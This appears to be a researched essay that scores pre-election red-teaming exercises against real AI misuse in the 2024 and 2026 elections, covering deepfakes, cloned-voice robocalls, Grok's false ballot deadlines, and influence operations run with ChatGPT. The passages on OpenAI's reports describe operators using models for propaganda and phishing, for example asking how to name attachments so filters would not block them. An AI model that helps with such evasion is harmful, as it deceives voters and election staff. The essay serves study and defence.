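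The White House planners correctly expected a foreign government to be responsible, but chose China instead of Russia. They also correctly expected a video, but assumed that making it would take AI. Their scenario smeared a Senate candidate, while the real video smeared an anonymous election worker, a more useful target for anyone who wants to discredit mail voting in general. New York's fakes of poll workers dumping ballots and Arizona's fake of an election nonprofit official throwing ballots in the garbage were closer to the real video in this respect.

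Later Russian fakes also targeted the voting process. PolitiFact describes a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant said he would vote for Harris many times, using several driver's licences. Another, on Election Day, claimed that Harris supporters had assaulted a Trump voter at a polling place in Wisconsin.

Officials in the White House drill had left public messaging to the states. The response in Bucks County was similar but smoother, with local officials speaking first and federal agencies naming the country responsible a day later. Lyngaas reports that under the policy tested in the drill, officials consider whether speaking out would weaken foreign meddling or only draw more attention to it. By that Friday the choice was fairly easy, because the video was already well known and the county had debunked it.

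Politics complicated the response less than planners might have feared. The county Republican committee said the video was meant to scare voters away from mail voting, and a political group that Elon Musk had launched to support Trump denounced it. Associated Press' *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots* (2024) mentions tabletop exercises among officials' preparations, but the speed of the response doesn't prove that the exercises helped. It also doesn't show how many people had already believed the video, or how many of them saw the correction.

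### Grok's false deadlines

Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, that named nine states where the "ballot deadline" had supposedly passed. The answer was wrong about all nine, including Michigan and Pennsylvania, which both campaigns badly wanted to win. If it had been right, Harris could not have replaced Biden on those states' ballots.

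Five secretaries of state complained to Musk in a letter of 5 August, published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). They wrote that only paying subscribers could use Grok, but that other people had copied its answer into posts that reached millions. Grok repeated the error for more than a week, until X corrected it on 31 July. The officials asked X to direct voters' questions to CanIVote.org, as OpenAI had promised to do with ChatGPT.

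Fernando (2024) reported that X had changed Grok by 26 August. According to The Decoder, Grok now directed people with election questions to Vote.gov, a federal government site. X had corrected the nine deadlines before the officials wrote, so the letter's apparent result was the new link. The link could also help people with other election questions if they followed it.

The AI Democracy Projects had found the same kind of mistake at a workshop in January, when four of the five models tested gave the wrong deadline for registering to vote in Nevada. The workshop did not test Grok, so it predicted a general weakness in chatbots rather than Grok's failure in particular. It was also right that chatbots could make this mistake without an attacker, since nobody seems to have tricked Grok into giving the false list.

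The workshop had imagined a voter asking a chatbot a question in private and acting on the answer. Grok's answer instead spread from a small number of subscribers to a very large audience, and it was mainly about whether parties could still change their candidates. Somebody who believed it might have thought Harris had no chance in Michigan but wouldn't necessarily have missed a deadline of their own, although some people may have misread "ballot deadline" as a deadline for voters.

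Officials could complain about this error because so many people had seen it. When a chatbot gives one person the wrong registration date, there is usually no public record, so researchers have to estimate the scale of the problem from how many people ask and how often the answers are wrong.

The best figure for how many people ask chatbots about elections comes from the 2026 midterms. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for election information, and that most of them had asked about candidates or issues. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In February, about half of adults had reported using chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), so roughly one chatbot user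 in six had asked about the election.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots, a larger share than reported using them in the other survey. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the poll excluded adults who weren't registered and asked about political information in general.

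If each of Pew's 8% had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could have misled them, the rate in the October audit for Innovating for the Public Good, then roughly 0.5% of adults, or more than a million people, would have received an answer that could have misled them. The true number could be lower, because most people asked about candidates or issues, or higher, because people can ask several questions and also see AI summaries in search results. It was probably lower in 2024, when fewer people used chatbots. Even a fraction of a million is far more people than Kramer called, though an answer that could mislead a voter doesn't always do so.

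### The recording from Slovakia

The Slovak recording of September 2023 came before all the AI exercises, so it is useful mainly for judging what planners learned from a real case. In the fake phone call, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, a liberal party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the coming election. The party lost the vote days later, in what the Munich Security Conference calls an upset.

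Slovakia showed that a fake recording could spread widely just before a vote, but not that it could change the winner. The Munich Security Conference calls the recording's role in the result uncertain. Its analysts also compared election results with polls and found no clear sign that AI had decided any election up to September 2024. The surprise result in Slovakia cannot settle the question, since the party could have fallen short because voters believed the fake, because undecided people decided late to back its rivals, or because the polls were wrong.

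In later scenarios, as in the Slovak case, the fake appeared late and accused somebody of tampering with the election. The White House planners used video instead of audio, but their fake also accused a candidate. Aspen Digital's checklist used audio, as in Slovakia, but the accused was a secretary of state. These similarities don't prove that the scenarios were copied from the Slovak case, though Harris and colleagues did name Slovakia as a model.

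Both features reappeared in the US in 2024, but in different cases. Kramer used a politician's cloned voice two days before a vote but accused nobody of fraud. Storm-1516 used an actor to produce false evidence of fraud twelve days before a vote. Neither case repeated Slovakia exactly, but a planner who expected some mixture of late timing, familiar voices and fraud claims would have anticipated both fairly well.

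### Scoring the matches

A deepfake of an election official giving voters false instructions was rehearsed but does not appear among these cases. Harris and colleagues made it one of the nine scenarios in their guide. The closest case is Kramer's robocall, which used the president's voice instead of an election official's. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on WIRED's 78 cases gives no example of such a deepfake.

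Lists built from national and international news could easily miss a fake county clerk, who would matter mainly to voters in one county. The scenario's absence from those lists is therefore weak evidence that it never happened, and it is best treated as unconfirmed rather than as a false alarm.

The table compares the three cases that happened after a relevant exercise or test. It leaves out Slovakia because there was no earlier prediction to score.

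| Real case | Closest earlier rehearsal or test | Actor | Medium | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Cloned voices in Arizona, December 2023 | Not named in the rehearsal; really a US consultant | Cloned voice by phone in both | Voters, where Arizona had election workers | Exposed before the vote; number of lost votes unknown |
| Bucks County video | White House drill, December 2023 | Russia, where the drill had China | Video in both, but the real one was staged | A poll worker smeared, where the drill had a candidate | Rebutted within three hours; number of believers unknown |
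| Grok's deadlines | AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | No attacker in either | Chatbot answers in both, but Grok's spread as posts | Voters in both | Seen by millions; effect on voting unknown |

The exercises and tests were best at predicting the medium, if content made without AI also counts. They anticipated cloned voices on the phone, videos of people destroying ballots, and chatbots that gave voters wrong dates. They predicted the target reasonably well, because most of the scenarios involved misleading voters about the election process, but they were less reliable about whom a fake would imitate or smear.

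The rehearsals were poor at predicting the actor. Most published scenarios didn't name one, and the White House drill named the wrong country. They were worst at predicting the effect, because they usually assumed that a fake would spread for some time before anyone could answer it. In New Hampshire, voters began calling the treasurer within minutes, and officials in Bucks County needed only an afternoon to answer the fake there.

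## Which threats were given too much weight?

Whether planners worried too much depends on what happened across the year's main elections. The quick responses in New Hampshire and Bucks County don't settle the question, because a fake that officials expose within hours may still have been worth preparing for. Tabletop exercises had concentrated on a foreign deepfake just before the vote and on AI-assisted attacks on election offices. Researchers such as Goldstein and colleagues had worried more about propaganda that language models would write in bulk.

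### The deepfake before the vote

Most of the White House drill's scenario came true about a month later, in Taiwan's election on 13 January 2024, but without the damage. Deepfake videos promoted hoaxes such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced the operation to China and, according to the Munich Security Conference, called it the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Microsoft's analysts found that on election day the same group posted a suspected AI recording of Terry Gou, a billionaire who had left the race, endorsing another candidate. YouTube removed it before many people heard it. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing had denounced as a separatist, still won.

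Foreign states had another chance to interfere in the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June, but the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) found no major operation capable of disrupting the vote. Planners were right about the timing, since websites known for disinformation published most about the elections in the last two weeks. But AI's share of the disinformation that fact-checkers identified stayed at around 4% in the weeks before the vote, slightly below the 5% of earlier months. A network called CopyCop posted videos with AI-made faces and voices of French and EU leaders, but such deepfakes were exceptions, and crude edits and misleading captions were more common.

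Some of the false stories about voting relied on real material. People shared real ballots with holes or clipped corners as evidence of fraud, when the marks were there to help voters with poor sight. In May, hackers broke into the website of Poland's national press agency and published a false report that the prime minister was mobilising people to go to Ukraine. They didn't need a convincing video because readers already trusted the agency.

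In the United States, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024), dated 21 October, warned that foreign influence efforts would intensify before Election Day and that some of the posts would probably be AI-made. It also described false Russian material accusing the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, of crimes earlier in his career. Intelligence analysts found signs of manipulation in that material, but those signs didn't establish that AI was used. The staged Bucks County video appeared three days after the update. Russia was active when the planners expected, but there is no credible evidence that a deepfake determined the election result.

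China was a less plausible attacker in a scenario set in the United States. A former senior US official told CNN that using the deepfakes China and Iran had prepared in 2020 required a "risk appetite" that Iran probably had and China did not. China's activity in Taiwan suggests that it was more willing to take that risk close to home.

### Romania's annulled election

The Munich Security Conference's comparison of results with polls ended in September 2024, so it didn't cover the year's hardest case, Romania's presidential election. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed far behind, came first with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad had already started voting. Officials later barred Georgescu from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest,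 won in May 2025.

The main allegations came from intelligence documents that President Klaus Iohannis declassified on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid around $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The documents also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. They compared the campaign to Russian methods used elsewhere, but offered little public proof that Russia had run it. Responsibility became less clear later that month, when the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in the government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

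Romania's Constitutional Court cited the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, along with undeclared funding, as reasons the vote had been unfair. But none of the main techniques described in the documents requires AI. People can run coordinated accounts and hide payments to influencers without it, and AI may have been used only to write some of the comments. Nobody has identified a deepfake that put Georgescu in first place. Much of what spread was real footage of him, meant to make him popular, whereas the deepfakes in the red-teaming exercises mostly smeared somebody or misled voters about the voting process.

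The European Commission's stress test of April 2024, which included networks of fake or coordinated accounts, was the closest rehearsal for what happened in Romania. Planners who had spent much more time on such networks than on deepfakes would have been better prepared than those who did the reverse.

Romania is a serious objection to concluding from 2024 that online manipulation is harmless. A court annulled an entire national election there, an outcome as severe as any in the American scripts. The annulment doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed, because the court ruled on whether the election had been free and fair, not on what the result would otherwise have been. The case supports rehearsing a late online shock that leaves officials unsure whether a result can stand. But it doesn't support making that shock a foreign deepfake, a threat the planners seem to have given too much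 weight.

The difficulty of making fakes probably didn't hold attackers back, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in early 2024 that image generators would often produce misleading election pictures. That finding doesn't settle whether company safeguards stopped some attacks.

### Propaganda in bulk

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to let propagandists write more, in better English and with more varied wording. AI companies could soon check this, because they can see what people ask their models to do.

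OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, describes five operations that the company stopped over three months. Two were Russian, one Chinese, one Iranian, and one was run by a commercial firm in Israel. Their operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix code. Some had the fake accounts reply to one another to make the posts look popular. Others gave themselves away by publishing the model's refusal messages. All five mixed AI text with older material, such as memes copied from the internet.

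OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) put the total at more than 20 by October, but that figure includes hackers and spammers as well as propagandists. Only four networks had produced anything about elections, and only the Rwandan one dealt exclusively with them. The table lists these four beside the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026.

| Operation | Origin | Use of the models | Audience | Source |
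|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Zeno, May 2024 | Israeli company | Comments on India's election | OpenAI stopped this activity within 24 hours | OpenAI |
| A2Z, June 2024 | Not named | Comments on European politics, account biographies | Mostly few or no reactions; some replies from real people | OpenAI |
| Rwandan network, July 2024 | Rwanda | Comments on Rwanda's election | Mostly few or no reactions | OpenAI |
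| Storm-2035, August 2024 | Iran | Articles and comments on the US election and other subjects | Mostly few or no reactions | OpenAI |
| Invented journalists, 2025–26 | Iran | Polishing articles, pitching editors, writing comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | Antoniuk |

OpenAI rated the four election networks on the Breakout Scale, which measures the reach of covert influence operations from 1 to 6. All four scored 2, meaning roughly that they had posted in several places without spreading to real communities. The case in the October report that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about a Russian "troll" supposedly using AI.

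Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, is an example of how such operations could produce content but struggled to spread it. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes articles of 700 to 900 words that the operators generated for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. More than a dozen fake accounts on X took both sides of the presidential race. OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles widely. After Microsoft exposed the operation, one user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian operations were more effective than Russian or Chinese ones. Clint Watts of Microsoft told NPR, in a story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, that much of Iran's focus was on "just breaking the ability of an election to occur", but hardly anyone liked Storm-2035's posts.

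OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products do little harm, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run themselves. It is also more likely to catch careless operators than careful ones. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The European Commission's memo cites Meta's finding that AI gave Russian operations only incremental gains, and Microsoft's assessment that AI had little influence on the European elections. Those companies also sell AI, so the judgement of US intelligence agencies is more useful.

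ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) states that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations, but had not revolutionised them. In a briefing covered by Michigan Public (2024), an official told reporters that Russia had produced the most AI content about the US election, and called AI a "malign influence accelerant". ODNI thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get round the restrictions in AI tools undetected, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the content well. The official quoted by The Washington Times (2024) said they were behind on all three.

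Russia's Doppelganger operation, which copied the websites of real news organisations, is a partial exception to the general finding of tiny audiences. Investigators found more than 1,200 posts on X in June 2024 that fitted its pattern, and the European Commission puts their combined views at over 4 million. That is about 3,300 views per post, a small but not negligible number. Doppelganger's operators wrote some material manually and used ChatGPT for some, so the views can't all be attributed to AI. A view also doesn't show that somebody read the post or changed their mind because of it.

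The forecast was therefore right that propagandists would use language models, but if anyone read it as a forecast of mass persuasion, it was wrong, at least in 2024. Goldstein and colleagues were careful to note that a propagandist would still need distribution and a receptive audience, among other things. It was mostly public warnings that gave mass persuasion too much weight. Tabletop exercises spent little time on slow campaigns of this kind.

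### The invented journalists of 2026

An operation exposed four weeks before the US midterms came closer to solving the distribution problem. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how it used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the US–Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

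Ahmed calls the articles fabricated news stories. The journalists were certainly invented, but the stories may not all have been, because the operators used ChatGPT largely to improve long articles about a real war. They also used it to prepare pitches to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News finding that the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review. The Middle East Monitor articles are better evidence of what AI added, because publishing there meant fooling an editor rather than just opening an account.

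Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who had traced the Bucks County video, told NPR that AI gave these operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. This supports what Goldstein and colleagues had predicted about foreign writers. They had also expected AI to give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda, and OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor for hire.

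But the operation was hardly mass persuasion. Nearly 100 articles in about 15 months is six or seven a month, which a few people with good enough English could write without AI. A publication's Facebook following doesn't show how many people read a particular article. The articles were mainly about the war and secondarily about American politics, so the operation provides little evidence about votes in the midterms.

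The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The people and the models were the same, and only the route to readers differed. Iran's 2024 articles had gone unread on websites that its own operatives controlled. Two years later, the better results came from publishing on other people's websites.

Russian operations exposed in 2026 borrowed credibility too, with AI playing a smaller part. In Peru, operatives said they had impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report on one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. NPR reports that OpenAI considered this perhaps the furthest-reaching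 influence operation it had found, although the Russians had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The operators also tried to place invented research papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. It concluded that AI was accelerating foreign operations without wholly revolutionising them, almost exactly what US intelligence had concluded in 2024. A Chinese-linked campaign that same year tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

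The Iranian case is a reason to give more weight to AI as an editor and translator for small groups with a plausible cover story. It only slightly weakens the argument that red teaming gave too much weight to a flood of persuasive text.

### Calls and emails to election offices

Callers in Arizona's exercise tried to fool election workers with cloned voices, but no well-documented case of this succeeding in 2024 has become public. This threat may therefore have been given too much weight, though the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about deepfakes and propaganda.

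Criminals and spies did use AI for phishing. OpenAI found that SweetSpecter, a group probably based in China, had asked its models which subjects would interest government employees and how to name attachments so that filters wouldn't block them. The group also sent malicious emails to OpenAI's own staff, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. In a separate case, OpenAI concluded that its models had helped phishers make fewer language errors and work faster, but had not given them new abilities. Neither case involved an election office.

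Most attacks on elections used simple methods. In Europe, pro-Russian activists flooded public websites with traffic until some briefly went down, and Ireland reported an attack on a voter registration site. The European Commission surveyed nearly 60 political parties, and five reported cyber incidents. One mentioned phishing aimed at its staff, and two parties said such activity was no higher than usual. In the United States, Google caught Iranian hackers phishing both presidential campaigns. On Election Day, the FBI reported hoax bomb threats against polling places in several states, many of them from Russian email domains, and one ordinary email of this kind can close a polling place for an hour.

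US intelligence agencies had seen no foreign effort to interfere in the conduct of the election by early September, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024). That is reassuring about foreign governments, but it came two months before the vote and doesn't cover domestic actors, such as an aggrieved American using a voice-cloning app. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* notes that activists and criminals may be more willing than states to attack. ODNI also could not rule out that criminals seeking a ransom would accidentally crash systems that an election needed.

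It is hard to know how much misuse went unreported, because a call to one clerk may never become public, especially if it worked and the county would rather keep quiet. A well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, states and industry had weakened before the 2026 midterms, which probably made information harder to collect.

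A random survey would help, but it would need to be large. The United States has around 10,000 local election offices. If investigators checked the calls and emails of 300 randomly chosen offices and found no AI-assisted attack, they could be 95% confident that attackers had reached no more than about 1% of all offices, or about 100. Ruling out attacks on more than ten offices would require checking about 2,600 and again finding none. Even then, investigators would have to be able to recognise an attack. Nobody has evidence close to this, so the record can't show that the Arizona organisers gave these attacks too much weight.

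### When a rare threat deserves the time

Defenders of the exercises can reply that threats shouldn't be judged by how often they occurred. An attack that closed polling places in a swing county could matter more than a hundred silly videos, so preparing for one is sensible even if it never happens. This is a good argument, but it needs to consider another factor besides probability and severity.

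The value of rehearsing a threat is roughly the chance that the attack happens, times the harm it would do to an unprepared office, times the share of that harm the rehearsal would prevent. Suppose a false court order has a 1% chance of reaching a county and would stop 5,000 people from voting, while a rumour about polling hours has an 80% chance of appearing and would stop 50. If practice would prevent half the harm in each case, rehearsing the court order saves 25 votes on average and rehearsing the rumour saves 20. The court order should therefore get slightly more rehearsal time, even though most counties will never see one.

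But if the chance of the false order is really one in a thousand, its value drops to 2.5 votes and the rumour should come first. Both figures are consistent with the public record. The severity argument is therefore strongest when evidence is poor, and an organiser could use it to defend almost any frightening scenario.

The value of *r* separates the threats better. An election worker can defeat a cloned voice by calling back on a known number, and the same habit works against a human impostor, so the training is useful even if AI attacks never come. County staff can do very little about a foreign deepfake that smears a candidate, so a long session on such a video is poor preparation for them, however severe the threat. The White House players had more reason to practise, because they had to decide who would speak and what to say.

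If repeated attempts did little harm in places that had never practised for them, that would suggest the rehearsed threat was given too much weight, even allowing for its severity. Taiwan's fakes and the 2024 text operations come close to this, although some of the defenders there were prepared. It would also count as evidence if a neglected threat did more preventable damage and the same preparation time could have been spent on it. Romania's coordinated accounts are a possible example, at least for regulators and platforms.

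Unannounced test calls would provide the most useful evidence on attacks against election offices. Organisers could randomly assign some offices to a drill, then later call every office with a false instruction in a cloned voice. If untrained staff called back to verify the instruction as often as trained staff, the drill would be taking time from other work. The organisers would also have to send some genuine but unusual instructions, because a clerk who has learned to refuse everything would pass the first test and could still keep voters from the polls.

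## Which uses did the exercises miss or underplay?

Nearly everything the planners rehearsed depended on deception, such as a clerk believing a false instruction in a cloned voice. But many of the people who used AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026 made little effort to hide it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. Fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both places had expected deceptive attacks on candidates but saw relatively few. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, said that people in India were using AI for voter outreach and political memes.

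Daepp and colleagues sort fakes of politicians by whether the maker hides the use of AI and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They use "deepfake" only for attacks that hide the use of AI, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

| Type | Is the AI hidden? | Portrayal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | No | Flattering | India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as a dancing rapper |
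| Auth fake | Yes, but the politician authorised it | Flattering | A candidate's speech dubbed into other languages |
| Deep roast | No | Hostile | A TikTok filter of a Taiwanese presidential candidate looking angry |
| Deepfake (narrow sense) | Yes | Hostile | An altered speech by a US congressman |

The tabletop exercises dealt almost entirely with hidden fakes. The interviews can't show how common each type was, because the researchers recruited interviewees through recommendations, and the Indian consultants among them had an interest in presenting their work as harmless. Fact-checkers' preparations may also have reduced the number of deceptive fakes.

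### Campaigns that didn't hide the AI

Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant in India, told the researchers that his team had deliberately made an AI image of a candidate look like a cartoon. He said people who understood the message did not care whether the picture was real. Obviously AI-generated images were also safer for the people making them, since a misleading portrayal could bring a defamation charge. Other Indian campaigns commissioned greetings in the candidate's cloned voice.

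Michigan Public reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used an AI video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, to endorse its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, won the presidency with Golkar's support after a campaign that also portrayed him as a likeable cartoon. In Pakistan, the party of jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used a clone of his voice to deliver speeches, including one claiming victory after the February 2024 vote.

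In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning. In 19 of them, the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's materials, not to mislead voters. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and openly used a voice clone to read them to voters, which is hard to object to. The Suharto video is more troubling because it shows him giving an endorsement he never gave, even though few viewers could have thought he was alive. Prabowo's cartoon contained no false statement, but it softened his image as a former general accused of human rights abuses.

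Some covert campaign work did not involve faking anyone. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that people trying to get a hashtag trending used ChatGPT to vary the captions so that fact-checkers would not notice the repetition and recognise a paid campaign. Goldstein and colleagues had predicted this exact technique in January 2023, but the tabletop exercises rarely took it up.

American campaigns bought almost no AI ads in 2024. In January 2026 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, released a 40-second AI ad that showed Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) described the ad as obviously fabricated and reported that such ads were rapidly becoming the norm by May. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count that month in *Cycle-to-date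 Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Later figures appear in the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Period | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer | Source |
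|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 elections | | Under $50,000 | | | Rogelberg |
| To late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | | | Wesleyan Media Project |
| To early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 69% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 88% | Over 70% | Rogelberg |
| Whole midterm campaign | | $187 million | | | Deck |

The final total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The 2024 figure may be too low, because researchers were paying less attention to AI ads then, but even if the true amount was ten times higher, spending rose more than 350-fold. The 2026 totals are also undercounts, because the project's staff relied on AI disclaimers, news reports and suspicious visuals, and would have missed AI use that left none of these signs.

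Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. In October, they were behind 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. To reach 90% of the ads, they would have had to produce about 200 more in under four weeks while everyone else produced none, so the 90% figure more likely refers to spending.

These totals cover everything sponsors spent on ads containing AI, whether or not the ads were deceptive. An ad counts in full even if the only AI in it is a handshake that replaces stock footage. The $19.7 million counted by May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on advertising in congressional and governors' races by then.

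Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes ads that show how little disclosure and honesty have to do with each other:

- In Michigan, a group attacking Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, invented a family photo of him with a controversial podcaster and four women in niqabs. The ad carried both a written and a spoken AI disclaimer.
- In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and disclosed nothing, which state law allowed. The scenes were invented, but they mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup.
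- In New York, the Republican candidate for governor ran an ad about a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. Nobody needs a disclaimer to know that she isn't real.

The Michigan ad seems the most misleading of the three, because a viewer who missed the disclaimer could easily take a family photo as evidence. Paxton's general election campaign against the Democrat James Talarico is harder to classify. One ad showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, which never happened. But in a Paxton ad, the AI Talarico repeated several things the real one had said, some out of context. An editor could have misled viewers in the same way with genuine clips.

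Local politicians used the same methods. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* reports that in an Ohio school board race in autumn 2025, three male candidates released AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a county Republican committee in Virginia released three AI ads attacking the state's governor.

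Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, searched for AI text and images on the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. As with video, the amount they detected rose significantly, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Challengers produced more than incumbents. State laws seemed to make little difference, though candidates for federal office used modestly less AI in states that had them. That isn't surprising, since most of those laws cover only deceptive material, and a chatbot-written page about road repairs is legal nearly everywhere. Because the study counted AI material whether or not it was deceptive, it can't show how much was misleading.

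No published exercise included a campaign openly paying to run AI attack ads against its opponent. The Bipartisan Policy Center's players came closest, but they left candidate deepfakes for others to address. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested part of this use in early 2024 by asking image generators for misleading pictures of candidates. Experts had also warned about fakes of candidates, and 16 states had passed laws on AI in campaigns before the 2024 vote, according to PolitiFact. A 2023 exercise focused on AI attack ads would have seemed misguided in November 2024, but by November 2026 it would have looked like a good prediction.

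Campaigns also found a use for chatbots that the tests had not anticipated. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reports that about 200 progressive campaigns used a tool called CampSight to see what chatbots were telling voters about them and to improve the answers, such as by publishing fuller policy pages. This is legitimate and similar to trying to shape press coverage. But pre-election chatbot tests mostly treated wrong answers as accidents or the work of foreign propagandists, not as something candidates might influence.

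### Did the ads move voters?

Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026, won his race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the election that AI-generated ads had failed to sway voters. Republicans bought most of these ads but lost races up and down the ballot.

The election results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Republicans could have lost for many other reasons, and if an ad took half a percentage point from Talarico, no one could detect that in a race he won anyway. The three men in Ohio did lose, and a candidate for mayor in Louisiana blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad, but neither race shows what would have happened without the AI.

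Shuham cites a poll of 1,568 likely voters in which about nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, with or without a disclosure. That disapproval gives campaigns good reason to worry, but people can disapprove of an ad and still remember its message. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an ad's emotional effect can persist even when voters know the ad is synthetic (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

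Research on disclaimers suggests that a labeled AI ad might hurt both its sponsor and its target. Marketplace (2024) describes an experiment with labels based on Michigan's and Florida's laws, which found that a label could backfire on the candidate who ran the ad. The political scientist quoted by The Express Tribune said disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading people. Both can be right, because a viewer may think less of the sponsor for using AI and still think less of the target because of the ad. A researcher also told Michigan Public that many voters never notice the disclaimer, so it does nothing for them.

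Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that strong direct effects on voters are unlikely, because one more message adds little to the many that voters already see during an election, but that weaker and indirect effects are conceivable. One such effect is that Talarico spent time and money answering claims his opponents had chosen, in an ad where he walked past television sets playing the attacks and denied them one by one. Distrust could be another, though it was widespread before most of the ads appeared. In a Marist University survey of March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

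A campaign could measure how an AI ad affects votes by showing it in randomly chosen areas and comparing the vote there with the vote in areas that saw the same message in an ad made without AI. Until somebody publishes such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that the ads had no large effect and nobody knows whether they had a small one.

### Jokes that candidates passed on

In August 2024 Donald Trump shared a set of pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Several came from a post labeled "satire" and showed AI-generated women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Two were real photographs of a Trump supporter who was also a Swift fan. Another showed Swift asking people to vote for Trump. Kapoor and Narayanan couldn't tell whether its maker had used AI or ordinary editing software.

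A satirist's picture of a candidate's imaginary fans is a joke, but when the candidate shares it as evidence of support, many more people see it and have a reason to take it seriously. Sharing the fakes may have backfired on Trump. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris three weeks later and mentioned them as a reason for making her position public.

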